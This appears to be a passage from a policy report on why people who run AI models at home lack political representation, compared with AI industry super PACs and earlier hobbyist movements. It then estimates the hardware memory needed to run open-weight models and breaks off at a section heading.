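A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. The best known in AI is Leading the Future. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported in January that the committee had taken in $50.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, together about half the total. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna also donated.

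In April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026), the two investors had given $25 million and the committee had more than $51 million on hand. This was probably a second $25 million, because the April filing covers a later period. The committee and its affiliates had started the year with $49.6 million. If the two balances are comparable, they had spent about $23 million by spring, though the April balance may leave out the affiliates.

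Meta has its own super PACs. Minkin (2025) reported for Issue One that the company had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them, including one for California. Tech Oversight put the technology industry's total spending on super PACs at $190 million during the early contests of 2026. These figures predate the main autumn campaign, so the final sums will be higher.

Home users would find it hard to match this. If all 2.2 million people in the rough estimate from Ollama's figures gave $10 each, they would raise $22 million, less than Andreessen and Horowitz gave in the first round. Nobody has a list of these people, so somebody would also have to find them before persuading them to give.

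It is also unclear whether home users would want the same thing as the industry's political donors. Bloomberg Government links the industry's political spending to its fight against a growing patchwork of state rules. The main state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a home user would save nothing if a candidate backed by Leading the Future repealed them, but might still dislike those laws on principle or worry about the next one.

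### The search for a home users' lobby

No registered lobbyist, political committee or membership body acting for home users turned up in watchdogs' reports, news coverage or lists of SB 1047's opponents. One may still exist, since a small group could have registered under a name that nobody would connect with AI models.

The lists of opponents are still informative, because a campaign usually wants to show how broad its support is. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, lists a16z, the California Chamber of Commerce, and associations for manufacturers, advertisers and market researchers. It also names several individuals as experts, including Jeremy Howard and a man described as a "Large Language Model Developer". None of the organisations is described as an association of hobbyists, and Chamber of Progress would have had good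 reason to include one if it had opposed the bill.

Press coverage gives a similar impression. Pirate Wires (2024) described the opponents who came forward that August as leaders from Silicon Valley, academia and Washington.

Commenting on a public consultation is much easier than lobbying, because anyone can do it. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open weights. It received more than 300 comments from people and organisations. No published count was found of how many came from individuals or self-described hobbyists, and the total doesn't show how many commenters ran models at home.

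### The 224 people who asked for a veto

The open letter asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 is easier to analyse because it gives each signatory's title and usually their employer. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* has 228 numbered signatures. Four names appear twice, three of them from the startup Kindo, so 224 people signed. The page's last update is dated September 16, 2023, but the bill didn't exist until 2024, so the year must be a mistake.

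None of the 224 described themselves as a hobbyist. About 80, more than a third, were founders or chief executives. Three worked for a16z, three for Meta, two for Nvidia and seven for Black Forest Labs, which publishes the weights of image generators. The rest were mostly engineers, academics, investors and staff of policy groups.

About 20 people named no organisation, and some of them may well have been home users. Two were retired, a few described themselves as independent or self-employed, and several wrote "N/A". One gave his title as "BDFL" ("benevolent dictator for life"), a joking term among open-source programmers for people who run their own projects. This count excludes a signatory who gave his organisation as "Open source AI community".

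The closest thing to a hobbyists' association was a Linux user group, a club for people who use the free operating system. Its president was the 214th signatory. The club is in northern France, so its members could not vote in Gavin Newsom's elections.

Some home users may have signed without being identifiable as such. The form evidently asked for a title and an organisation, which is why so many people appear as "Mr", and it had no obvious place to mention running models in the evening. Adam Hibble signed as chief executive of Mancer Labs but began his message to the governor "As an independent researcher". Siddhartha Jain signed as a senior research scientist at Nvidia but wrote as a member of the open-source community, in which "we're reliant on pre trained LLMs put out by big orgs". A count by employer would include Jain under Nvidia, although his message sounds much more like the members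 of r/LocalLLaMA.

The numbered list also omits at least two people whose messages appear below it, a teacher at UCLA and a doctoral student. But it is complete enough to show that the organisers mainly reached people with a professional interest in AI.

Few of the messages concern private use. The writers predicted that startups would leave California, that academic research would suffer and that China would benefit. Those who mentioned open source generally feared that large companies would stop publishing models, which is also the home user's main worry. One founder made a similar argument for a business reason, saying his company could compete only by using open models.

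### What happens off the record

Federal lobbying records are designed to cover paid work, so they would omit most of what volunteers do. An organisation with its own lobbyists needs to register only if it spends more than about $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an unpaid individual who phones a senator's office never has to. Senators' offices may tally such calls but rarely publish the totals. If a thousand home users had phoned about Hawley's import ban, the calls would not appear in any lobbying report.

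The federal totals also leave out state lobbying. SB 1047, the bill that produced the most argument about individual developers, was a California bill, and lobbyists in Sacramento report to the state. The table above therefore doesn't include what firms spent to defeat it.

Forum posts are public but don't count as lobbying. Comments about regulation on r/LocalLLaMA may have reached officials indirectly, since congressional staff read Reddit and journalists sometimes report what they find there. That kind of influence is almost impossible to trace, but it would be rash to assume there was none.

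The most important gap concerns home users who also work for the firms. An engineer at Meta may run models at home, care about open weights for personal reasons and argue for them at work. Donation records would list that engineer under Meta. If enough engineers feel this way, home users have some influence inside the companies that publish models, and that influence may matter more than a small lobbying office. But these employees can't argue very far against their employer's interest, and the company could overrule them if it decided to stop publishing weights.

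### Who could dismiss the people who speak for them?

Several organisations could plausibly claim to speak for home users. The three tests are whether they share an interest with those users, whether they are organised, and whether the users could dismiss or correct them. All are organised, but they differ in their interests and in whom they answer to.

| Possible spokesman | Who mainly pays | Who chooses the leaders | What home users can do |
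|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Investors and business customers | Shareholders | Complain or use another library |
| Mozilla | Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox | The board chooses its own members | Complain or change browser |
| Linux Foundation | Corporate members | Mostly corporate members | Take part in its projects |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Donors, many of them individuals | The board chooses its own members | Stop donating |
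| American Innovators Network | a16z, Y Combinator and other backers | Presumably its backers | Very little |
| a16z | Investors in its funds | Its partners | Very little |

Hugging Face probably shares the most interests with home users. Its library would be much less useful without the individuals who compress and adapt models, and any rule that made it delete files would hurt it. It also hears from home users constantly through the discussions attached to each model. But shareholders choose its directors, and Nvidia will be the only shareholder if it completes the purchase that Gladstein describes in his essay on dissidents. Users could move to another library, but they would have to rebuild much of what makes this one useful.

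Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has long argued for open software. Its interest in open weights may be less commercial than a chipmaker's, since it doesn't rely on selling AI. But it depends on Google, whose best models are closed. That makes it awkward for Mozilla to speak for people who avoid the big companies' services, though it doesn't mean Google tells Mozilla what to say about AI.

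Individuals could once join the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system and many other open-source projects, and elect some of its board members. The foundation removed that right in 2016, which left volunteers without a vote. The change had some logic, since the foundation is a trade association and companies pay for most of its work.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, comes closest to passing the test of accountability. It relies heavily on individual donors, whom it calls members, and would notice if thousands of them left, but they don't elect its board. It also works on much more than AI, so a home user who stopped donating over its position on model weights would also withdraw support from its work on surveillance.

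The American Innovators Network, which a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator helped launch in 2025, lobbies state legislatures on behalf of startups. Home users have no obvious way to join, but the network, like a16z, speaks for founders and doesn't claim to represent hobbyists.

Hobbyists could hardly expect investors to represent them better than they represent founders. In a16z's *Inside Little Tech*, a podcast episode from 2026, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, admits that he represents Little Tech without being a founder, and that officials tell him they would rather talk to the startup than to its investor. Andrew Chen, who runs the firm's programme for very new companies, says flying to Washington makes no sense for a typical team of two or three people working at a kitchen table, who may not know within three months whether they have a company.

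Chen offers to bring officials together with "five or 10 really curated" startups. This is better than nothing, and the firm has arranged such meetings before. But the firm chooses which founders the officials meet. A founder who disagrees with the firm on policy may hesitate to say so in front of an investor that has put up to a million dollars into the business and might put in more.

In the same conversation, Perault describes two people in a California garage who must comply with many laws from the moment they start building, and he names SB 53 as one of them. Training a model large enough to fall under that law would have cost about $100 million at 2024 prices, far more than two people with a million dollars could afford. Some of the other rules he mentions, such as those on disclosing training data, may well apply to them. A founder could have corrected the claim about SB 53, but those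 too busy to go to Sacramento don't have time to check what their investor tells people there either.

Founders have one advantage over hobbyists, which is that a16z owns part of their companies. The firm makes most of its money from the few that succeed, so it loses if a law ruins them. Chen also says the firm makes its reputation by how it treats founders, who can take their next idea to another investor. The firm owns no share in a hobbyist, so it would gain from one mainly if they started a company. Chen lists a popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub among the things he looks for in a founder.

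### Letting the firms pay

Home users may have no lobby because they don't need one. Firms with millions of dollars at stake already oppose restrictions on open weights, and an extra $20 from a home user would make no difference. On Olson's theory, a home user does best to contribute nothing and benefit from the firms' efforts.

The 2026 dispute over Chinese models shows how well home users can do when firms lobby for something those users also want. When the Trump administration was considering a ban, Nvidia, Microsoft and many other firms objected publicly within days. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had given $26 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", as Forlini reported. In early December, Americans could still download Chinese models. Home users got what they would have wanted without doing anything themselves, though the firms'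 lobbying may not have been the reason, since officials also had other doubts about a ban.

It works best when a rule can't easily exempt some users, as with a ban on a file, because Microsoft can't protect its own access without arguing against the ban for everybody. The firm must also have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign and keep the same goal until the matter is settled.

Company lobbying stops protecting home users when lawmakers can give companies what they want separately. A hypothetical bill might have two clauses. The first makes publishers guarantee their models, and would cost companies $50 million and home users $10 million. The second makes individuals register every modified model they run, and would cost companies nothing and home users $40 million. A company could sensibly spend $2 million to remove the first clause, which would save home users $10 million at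 no expense to them. But no company has a reason to spend anything on removing the second. If a senator offered to drop the first clause in exchange for silence about the second, the company would gain by accepting, and home users would lose $40 million through a deal they had no part in.

The figures are invented, but officials did discuss a similar measure, an executive order that would have made American companies guarantee the security of any Chinese model they hosted. They abandoned it before Kimi K3 appeared. A large cloud company might have tolerated the order, or even welcomed it if smaller competitors couldn't afford the guarantee. A firm such as Replit, which mainly wants cheap models, could have bought access from such a company. Somebody who wanted the file on their own computer might have found that the library had deleted it. The firms would have had less reason to keep fighting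 the order when home users most needed their help.

A home user also can't tell in advance which kind of case they are in, because the firms negotiate in private. By the time a compromise becomes public, it may be too late to object. Even without matching Meta's 86 lobbyists, an organised group would have somebody whose job was to read the draft. If that person knew the difference between hosting a model and downloading it, they could raise the problem before the vote.

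The absence of home users from the veto letter doesn't fit the free-riding argument perfectly, either. Lobbying is expensive, but signing a form on a website takes a minute, so even a small wish to be heard might be enough to make someone sign. Over 61,000 people had commented on r/LocalLLaMA by January 2025, yet no one who signed the letter described themselves as a hobbyist. Perhaps the letter never reached the forum, or the home users who did sign gave their job titles. Others may have thought a governor would ignore someone who signed as "Mr, N/A".

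## Comparable cases: how other hobbyists gained or lacked political influence

Other hobbyists have faced laws or business decisions that threatened their pastime, and some left a record of political activity that home AI users lack. Radio amateurs and model aircraft fliers built national associations in the United States. Video-game players in Europe collected more than a million signatures before they had a permanent organisation. American cryptocurrency owners also have a large organisation, but a company set it up.

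### Radio amateurs and the 200-metre limit

Until late 1912, Americans could set up a radio transmitter anywhere without a licence, according to White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*. The bill that ended this freedom did not at first provide for amateur transmitters, according to United States Early Radio History, White's online archive. Congress amended it before President Taft signed it in August 1912. The resulting Radio Act recognised amateurs but required them to get licences. It also kept most of them to a wavelength of 200 metres, which had a short range with the equipment of the time, and some people expected them to give up.

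Hugo Gernsback, who published the magazine *Modern Electrics*, took credit for the amendment. In his account, reproduced by United States Early Radio History, the bill's sponsor realised that the amateur "could not be muzzled" with such a magazine to champion him, and took the 200-metre limit from one of its editorials. Gernsback also sold radio parts, so the amateurs he spoke for were his customers. He may well have helped to keep them on the air, but the limit he boasted of suggesting was also their biggest problem for the next decade.

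Hiram Percy Maxim, an engineer and businessman in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the radio amateurs' national association, the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), in 1914 to get around the limited range of their stations. His own one-kilowatt station could reach 100 miles or more in good conditions, about the best the law and the technology allowed, according to *Getting Organized*, a history of the hobby. Maxim had found that messages travelled long distances more reliably through organised relay stations, according to ARRL. At 100 miles a hop, a message from Hartford to Chicago would need about seven stations in between. Members could therefore benefit from one another's stations immediately, whether or not they cared about politics.

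The government closed all amateur stations when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. After the armistice, the Navy wanted to keep control of radio. Maxim testified against the plan, league members wrote to Congress, and the bill failed. By 1925 the league had three representatives at a national radio conference chaired by Herbert Hoover, then the Commerce Secretary.

Licensing helped the league recruit amateurs. In June 1914 the *New York Sun* put the number of amateur operators in the hundreds of thousands, yet only a little over 6,000 were on the air by 1917. Many of the others may only have listened. Licences distinguished the amateurs who transmitted from those who only listened, and the government published lists of licensed stations, so recruiters knew where to find them.

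Today the league is a nonprofit association that gives amateurs technical help and represents them to regulators, as Marinaro describes in *Amateur Radio Comes of Age in Connecticut*. Members pay dues and elect the directors, though most licensed amateurs don't belong. The league also sells books and advertising, and some of its advertisers are equipment makers, so it isn't wholly independent of them. It doesn't always win. In 1988 the Federal Communications Commission reassigned the frequencies from 220 to 222 megahertz from amateurs to commercial users, over the league's objections.

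### An exemption that lasted six years

Model aircraft fliers had a national association long before they needed to lobby Congress. The Academy of Model Aeronautics dates from 1936 and had roughly 150,000 members in 2012. Their dues buy liability insurance, which many flying fields require, so people join even if they have no interest in lobbying. Olson found the same kind of selective incentive in medical associations.

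The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was preparing rules for small drones that could also have covered model aeroplanes. The Academy of Model Aeronautics lobbied for an exemption and got one in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012. Under the act, the agency "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the owner flew it for fun, kept it out of the way of crewed aircraft and met a few other conditions. One condition was following the safety guidelines of a nationwide community organisation, which in practice meant the academy.

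Then cheap drones that almost anyone could fly came onto the market, and their buyers didn't need a club to teach them. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners to register. John Taylor, a lawyer who flew drones as a hobby, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the register broke the 2012 law. He could win only because the academy had already secured that law. Congress restored the register that December and repealed the exemption itself in October 2018.

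Recreational fliers still have lighter rules than commercial pilots, but they must now register, pass a short safety test and get permission to fly near many airports. More than 900,000 had registered by the end of 2018, several times the academy's membership, so the academy could vouch for only a minority of the people now flying.

Commercial drone companies also wanted Congress to repeal the exemption. They hoped to share the sky with hobbyists and wanted officials to be able to identify every aircraft in it. The hobbyists flew similar machines, sometimes the same ones, but wanted Congress to keep the exemption.

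### Video-game players and 1.3 million signatures

In April 2024 the French publisher Ubisoft shut down *The Crew*, a racing game that needed the company's servers, and everyone who had bought it lost access. In response, Ross Scott, an American who makes videos about games, started a campaign called Stop Killing Games. Campaigners want publishers to leave games playable after ending support, for example by releasing a version that runs without the publisher's servers.

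European supporters used a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if it gets a million valid signatures and meets minimum signature counts in at least seven member states. The petition got 350,000 signatures in its first month and only 10,000 in its second, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *How the 'Stop Destroying Videogames' ECI went viral* (2025). By June 2025, with two months left, it had 450,000.

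Scott then released a blunt video saying that the petition was almost dead and blaming much of the trouble on a popular streamer who had spoken against it. Several of the best-known video makers in gaming backed the petition, and it gained 160,000 signatures in one day. The European Commission (2026) announced in *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* that national authorities had validated 1,294,188 signatures and that the petition had passed the minimum in 24 countries.

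Around 4,000 volunteers did the work, or about one for every 320 valid signatures. They coordinated on the chat service Discord, with an inner circle of 70 to 80 organisers. Teams of 20 entered the chat of a live broadcast together to get the host's attention, or made a small donation so that the host would read their message aloud. This suited people who already spent their evenings on Discord and in broadcast chats, and it took very little money.

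The campaign had little money, and an opponent objected to its use of unpaid labour. In July 2025 an anonymous complaint to the EU accused the organisers of hiding a major contribution in the form of Scott's time, which the complainant valued at €63,000 to €147,000. Organisers must disclose sponsors who give more than €500, but the rules exempt volunteers, according to PC Gamer's *Stop Killing Games is facing a complaint in the EU*.

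The Commission replied on June 16, 2026 that it could not at this stage propose a legal duty to keep games playable, partly because of publishers' intellectual property rights. Instead, it promised to hold talks with the industry and consumer representatives by the end of the year to work towards a code of conduct, according to the European Commission's *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026). It also said that players may already be entitled to a partial refund if a game closes sooner than they could reasonably expect.

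A voluntary code is much less than the players had asked for. EGDF, the European federation of game developers, welcomed the idea, which suggests that its members don't expect it to cost them much. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) sets out the Commission's legal reasons, which were that any new duty would have to balance the interests of consumers against the rights of those who own the games. The campaign's lack of money therefore doesn't fully explain the outcome. Paid lobbyists would have faced the same objection, although they might have been better prepared to answer it.

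The shortage of money probably mattered more in California. Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced AB 1921, which would have required publishers, with some exceptions, to offer an offline mode, community servers or something similar when they discontinued a game. The Assembly passed the bill 43 to 16 in late May 2026, but it stalled in a Senate committee, according to Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*. VGC's *US bill requiring paid games to be playable after they shut down* reports that four Democrats on the committee voted for it, three Republicans voted against it, and the other members abstained. Rodriguez-Amat reports that the committee passed the bill, which appears to be a mistake.

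An abstention had the same effect as a vote against, because the bill needed a majority of the committee. A volunteer wrote afterwards that the campaign had no American budget, no paid staff in California and nobody lobbying in person, while the publishers' trade association had brought in a lobbyist. That account comes from the losing side, but a lobbyist can visit an undecided senator in person, which a campaign can't do through a Discord server. The committee agreed that the bill could come back for another vote.

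The campaign has since tried other routes. In Europe it hopes to add a duty on shutdowns to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law (Techdirt, *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU*, 2026). The Commission presented its draft in November (Steininger, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The campaign will face opposition from game companies, which are already fighting the act for other reasons. Two trade bodies called its limits on loot boxes (packs of random rewards that players pay for), virtual currency and similar features unworkable (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026).

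US Representative Ritchie Torres of New York announced a federal bill on game ownership in October, as Wilde (2026) reported in *US lawmaker calls videogame purchases rentals disguised as sales*. According to a petition asking the next Congress to pass such a law, more than 65 percent of Americans play games, but the petition had only 1,271 signatures in the version of Players Alliance HQ's *Congress* from around mid-November. The petition was new, so the number may have grown. Even so, the low count suggests that a hobby's size is not a reliable measure of its political strength.

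Scott and his colleagues also plan to turn the campaign into a permanent organisation that lobbies in Europe and the United States, according to heise online's *“Stop Killing Games” becomes an NGO*. Stop Killing Games already lists directors for both regions on its website and promises to publish its bylaws once the new bodies legally exist. The bylaws should show whether the 1.3 million people who signed, or at least the 4,000 who volunteered, will be able to replace the leaders.

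### Stand With Crypto and the company behind it

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, launched Stand With Crypto in August 2023, two months after the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company for running an unregistered exchange. The organisation asked cryptocurrency owners to contact politicians, and it graded members of Congress on their support for cryptocurrency. Joining was free, and within a year it counted more than a million "advocates".

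That number is the organisation's own count of people who signed up, and there seems to be no independent measure of how many went on to call an office, attend a meeting or change their vote. If they volunteered at the same rate as the people who signed the video-game petition, a million of them would include about 3,100 active members, though the real number could be much higher or lower. The large donations in cryptocurrency politics came from other sources, mainly companies such as Coinbase, Ripple and a16z, which gave to a super PAC called Fairshake.

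Many of the people who signed up presumably want clearer rules for cryptocurrency, and Coinbase gave them an easy way to say so. But an exchange's customers may also want lower fees, or stronger protection if the exchange goes bankrupt, and an organisation that Coinbase founded is unlikely to campaign for either. Gernsback had done something similar in 1909, when he founded the Wireless Association of America, which radio amateurs could join without paying dues. The association was his own, and the league, which had elected directors, outlasted it.

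### What the successful groups had

The table compares the four cases, and home users, on things that seem to have helped hobbyists act politically.

| Group | Licence or register | Dues | Single clear threat | Independence from suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio amateurs | Government licences from 1912 | Yes | Loss of the airwaves | Mostly, though suppliers buy advertising |
| Model aircraft fliers | Academy's membership list; federal register from 2015 | Yes, with insurance | Federal drone rules | Mostly |
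| Video-game players | Signatures for one petition | No | Publishers shutting down games | Yes, publishers oppose them |
| Stand With Crypto | Sign-up list | No | Federal action against exchanges | No, Coinbase founded it |
| Home users | None, though companies have lists of accounts | No | Only at times | They have no organisation, and companies supply their models |

Dues seem to matter most for how long a group lasts. The two associations that charged them were still fighting bills decades later, whereas the video-game campaign nearly collapsed after one good month and recovered because of a video. A clear threat can replace money for a while, especially if people have already lost something they paid for, but without money a group can't pay anyone to sit through committee hearings.

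Model aircraft fliers had more of these advantages than video-game players did, but still lost their exemption. In 2012 legislators could picture a club member at a flying field, but by 2018 they were more likely to picture a stranger with a drone near an airport. An exemption for home users of AI could be lost the same way if the models that fit on a gaming card became much more dangerous, or if one person used such a model to do something terrible.

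Four cases can't show which of the four features gave hobbyists influence, because several of the features changed together. The institutions also differ, since the Commission has to answer a petition with a million valid signatures and Congress has no such duty. The choice of cases is biased too. Radio amateurs and model fliers are easy to study because they founded associations that kept records and wrote their own histories. Hobbyists who quietly gave up when a new law made their hobby difficult probably left no such records. Their hobbies may well outnumber the famous ones, so these cases probably make organising look easier than it is.

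Home users clearly have only one of the four advantages, a threat, and they have it only some of the time. Hawley's import ban would be a good threat to organise against because it would apply to files already popular on home computers. Home users would also have an easier task in one respect than the video-game players, who needed a majority for a new law and could be stopped by abstentions. Home users mostly want to prevent new restrictions, so a committee that reached no decision would help them.

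Home AI users have less reason than radio amateurs to want a government register. Radio amateurs gained something from licensing because they shared the airwaves and, without rules, would have interfered with one another's signals. Running a model at home doesn't interfere with anyone else's model, and many home users chose to do it so that nobody would know what they were doing. They would probably see a register as a threat to their privacy.

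However, companies already have lists of users. Hugging Face or Ollama could write to millions of account holders and ask them to contact Congress, much as Coinbase did with cryptocurrency owners. This is probably the quickest way for home users to become visible in politics. But the company would decide when to write and what to ask for, and it would be unlikely to ask users to oppose something it wanted.

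An independent association would need to offer something people want apart from political work, as the radio league did with its relays and the academy does with its insurance. Members of r/LocalLLaMA already lend one another computing power and test compressed models together. A group that charged a small fee to check model files for security flaws, for example, might attract enough subscribers to also pay someone to read proposed legislation.

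## What home computers can run, and what the largest releases offer their owners

An association of home users would soon have to take a position on frontier-scale release, which means publishing the weights of models near the top in size and ability. The firms that defend open weights care a great deal about these releases. Home users have less obvious reason to care, since most of them can't run the models, but they may still benefit indirectly.

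### Memory for the weights

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 13.5 GB. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so at 4 bits it needs 1,400 GB.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | 24 GB cards needed for the weights alone |
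|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 202.5 GB | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 59 |

Running a model takes more memory than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 0.54 bytes per weight, the typical figure for 4-bit models in practice, instead of 0.5. It adds about 7 GB for intermediate results, which the program keeps for every token of a conversation to avoid recalculating them, and about 2 GB for other software needs. On these assumptions, a 24 GB card can hold a model of about 27 billion weights, and a 32 GB card about 40 billion.

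Those figures assume a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. Some models write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, and the intermediate results could then take 16 GB. By the same formula, the 24 GB card would have room for only about 11 billion weights. Users can compress the intermediate results, or move part of the model into the computer's main memory, which slows the answer.

### Why mixture of experts doesn't save memory

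Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model's weights for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the published details of K3 show how it works. In nearly every layer, most of the weights are divided among 896 "experts". For each token, a small part of the network scores the experts, and the model uses the 16 with the highest scores, along with two that it always uses. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 104 billion weights are active for each token, less than 4 percent of the total.

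The computer needs quick access to all the model's experts, not just the 104 billion weights, or 52 GB, used for a single token. The 16 experts used in each of the 92 layers can change with every token, and the program can't identify them until it reaches that layer. The design reduces calculation, which is why a company can run such a model cheaply for thousands of customers, but it doesn't reduce storage.

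A home user could keep the experts on a disk and fetch them as needed, but the model would run very slowly. The dimensions in Moonshot's description imply roughly 33 million weights per expert, so 16 experts in each of 92 layers come to about 49 billion weights, or 24 GB, for each token. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second, so each token would take around three and a half seconds and a 500-token answer about half an hour. In practice the answer would take much longer, because K3 always writes out its reasoning first.

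On a smaller scale, the same design suits home computers well. Tunguz notes that Qwen3.6 35B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, while the smaller version uses all 27 billion of its weights. The larger model needs 4 GB more memory but reads a ninth as much of it for each token. A computer whose memory delivers 60 GB a second could therefore generate at most about 40 tokens a second with the larger model and four with the smaller one. The difference in speed probably helps explain why the larger model came first in Tunguz's count of what people use for programming at home.

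### What gamers own

The best regular figures on household graphics cards come from a monthly survey by Steam, the online shop for PC games. In July 2026, 25.9 percent of systems had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3 percent had 8 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026). That month, 16 GB was the most common size for the first time.

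The typical well-equipped gamer can't comfortably run the 27-billion-weight model that enthusiasts like. Its weights would just fit on a 16 GB card, leaving little memory for a conversation. Epoch AI's formula suggests that such a card can hold about 13 billion weights, which is probably a little low because smaller models also need less memory for intermediate results.

The survey samples people who play PC games, and home users of AI may own different machines. Some bought a larger card to run models. Others use Apple computers, which are rare among gamers and have one pool of memory shared by the processor and graphics chip. But most households don't own a gaming card. The survey may also misread some machines. Readers of Tom's Hardware noticed that the share of systems with 64 GB of graphics memory had risen by half a percentage point in a month, and suspected that the survey was counting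 ordinary memory as graphics memory.

### Attempts to run a trillion weights at home

In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3, a hardware guide initially listed eight data-centre cards with 80 GB each as sufficient. Another user pointed out that the cards would hold 640 GB in total, while the download is about 1,540 GB. The estimate relied on users compressing the model to a quarter of its size, as they do with most others. But Moonshot had already trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so the download size already reflected the usual saving.

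The corrected estimate was 22 such cards, at $550,000 to $660,000. The user who spotted the mistake instead recommended 16 Nvidia DGX Spark desktop computers, which would cost about $100,000 including networking equipment. People had connected 16 of them before, but this user's group had not yet run K3 that way. Someone in Norfolk, England, offered a crate of beer to anyone local who could show the model working in a home.

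Another thread on Moonshot AI's page contained a more optimistic plan. Its writer proposed a used server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and two old data-centre cards, for $6,000 to $9,000. The writer expected 3 to 6 tokens a second, which is close to reading speed, but an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about one to two hours. The writer had not built the machine, and others doubted both the speed and the price. One reported that a used 128 GB memory module cost about $1,800, so the 12 modules the server needed would alone cost about $21,600.

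The most useful reply came from a user who had built something smaller. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to about 2 bits per weight, on used servers that cost about $2,200 each, and got roughly 15 tokens a second. Two gaming cards raised that to 30. A determined hobbyist can therefore run models well beyond what fits on one card, but nearly everyone still can't afford the hardware for Kimi K3. The few who could would be more like a small company than a student with a laptop.

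### Gains from models that home users can't run

A large open model can help train a small one. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also released several smaller models trained on R1's outputs. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, and the version DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 62 percent. Both take up the same memory, so anyone able to run the first could run the second. In May 2025, a model with only 8 billion weights, trained on the outputs of an updated R1, scored 61 percent.

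That is strong evidence that home users gain from large models, but it doesn't prove they gain from the *release* of large models. Training a small model on a large one requires the large model's outputs, not its weights. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on reasoning from Google's Gemini, which is closed, and it scored 59.6 percent. With reasoning from R1, it scored 63.6 percent, about eight more correct answers out of 198. A company can also train privately and publish only the small model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20B, which fits on many gaming cards and scored 62 percent, while keeping its best models closed.

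Publishing the large model still makes the supply of small ones less dependent on a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't let customers use outputs to build competing models, and a company can hide its model's reasoning or close a customer's account. A group that runs the weights on its own servers can see the reasoning and doesn't need an account, although the licence may set conditions.

Users may also gain from hosted access. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The $100,000 cost of the desktop cluster would buy 10 billion output tokens. Producing them at 25 tokens a second, day and night, would take almost 13 years. Renting is clearly the better choice for anyone who mainly wants the model's answers.

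The price is half that of Claude Opus 5.5 but no lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The advantage of open weights is that other companies can host the same model and compete on price, or keep an old version running after its developer stops offering it. Home users who want privacy gain less, because they can choose which company sees their text but can't avoid showing it to one.

The benefits of competition are real but hard to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Open models presumably contribute to the economic forces. The very large ones probably matter most, because they come closest to the closed models that people pay for. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, scored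 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 405B a year later. Many home users also pay for a closed model, so they benefit as customers.

Finally, having a copy of a published model protects against losing access to it. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it a benefit of open weights that providers can't change the model or shut it down. A hobbyist who can't run Kimi K3 could still store it on an ordinary 2-terabyte disk and wait for memory to get cheaper.

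This insurance would be most valuable if the releases stopped, which could happen. According to a July article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release (CNAS, 2026). But the insurance covers only models that companies have already published. A small model on a home user's own disk, which they can use the same day, protects them better.

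### How soon frontier ability reaches a gaming card

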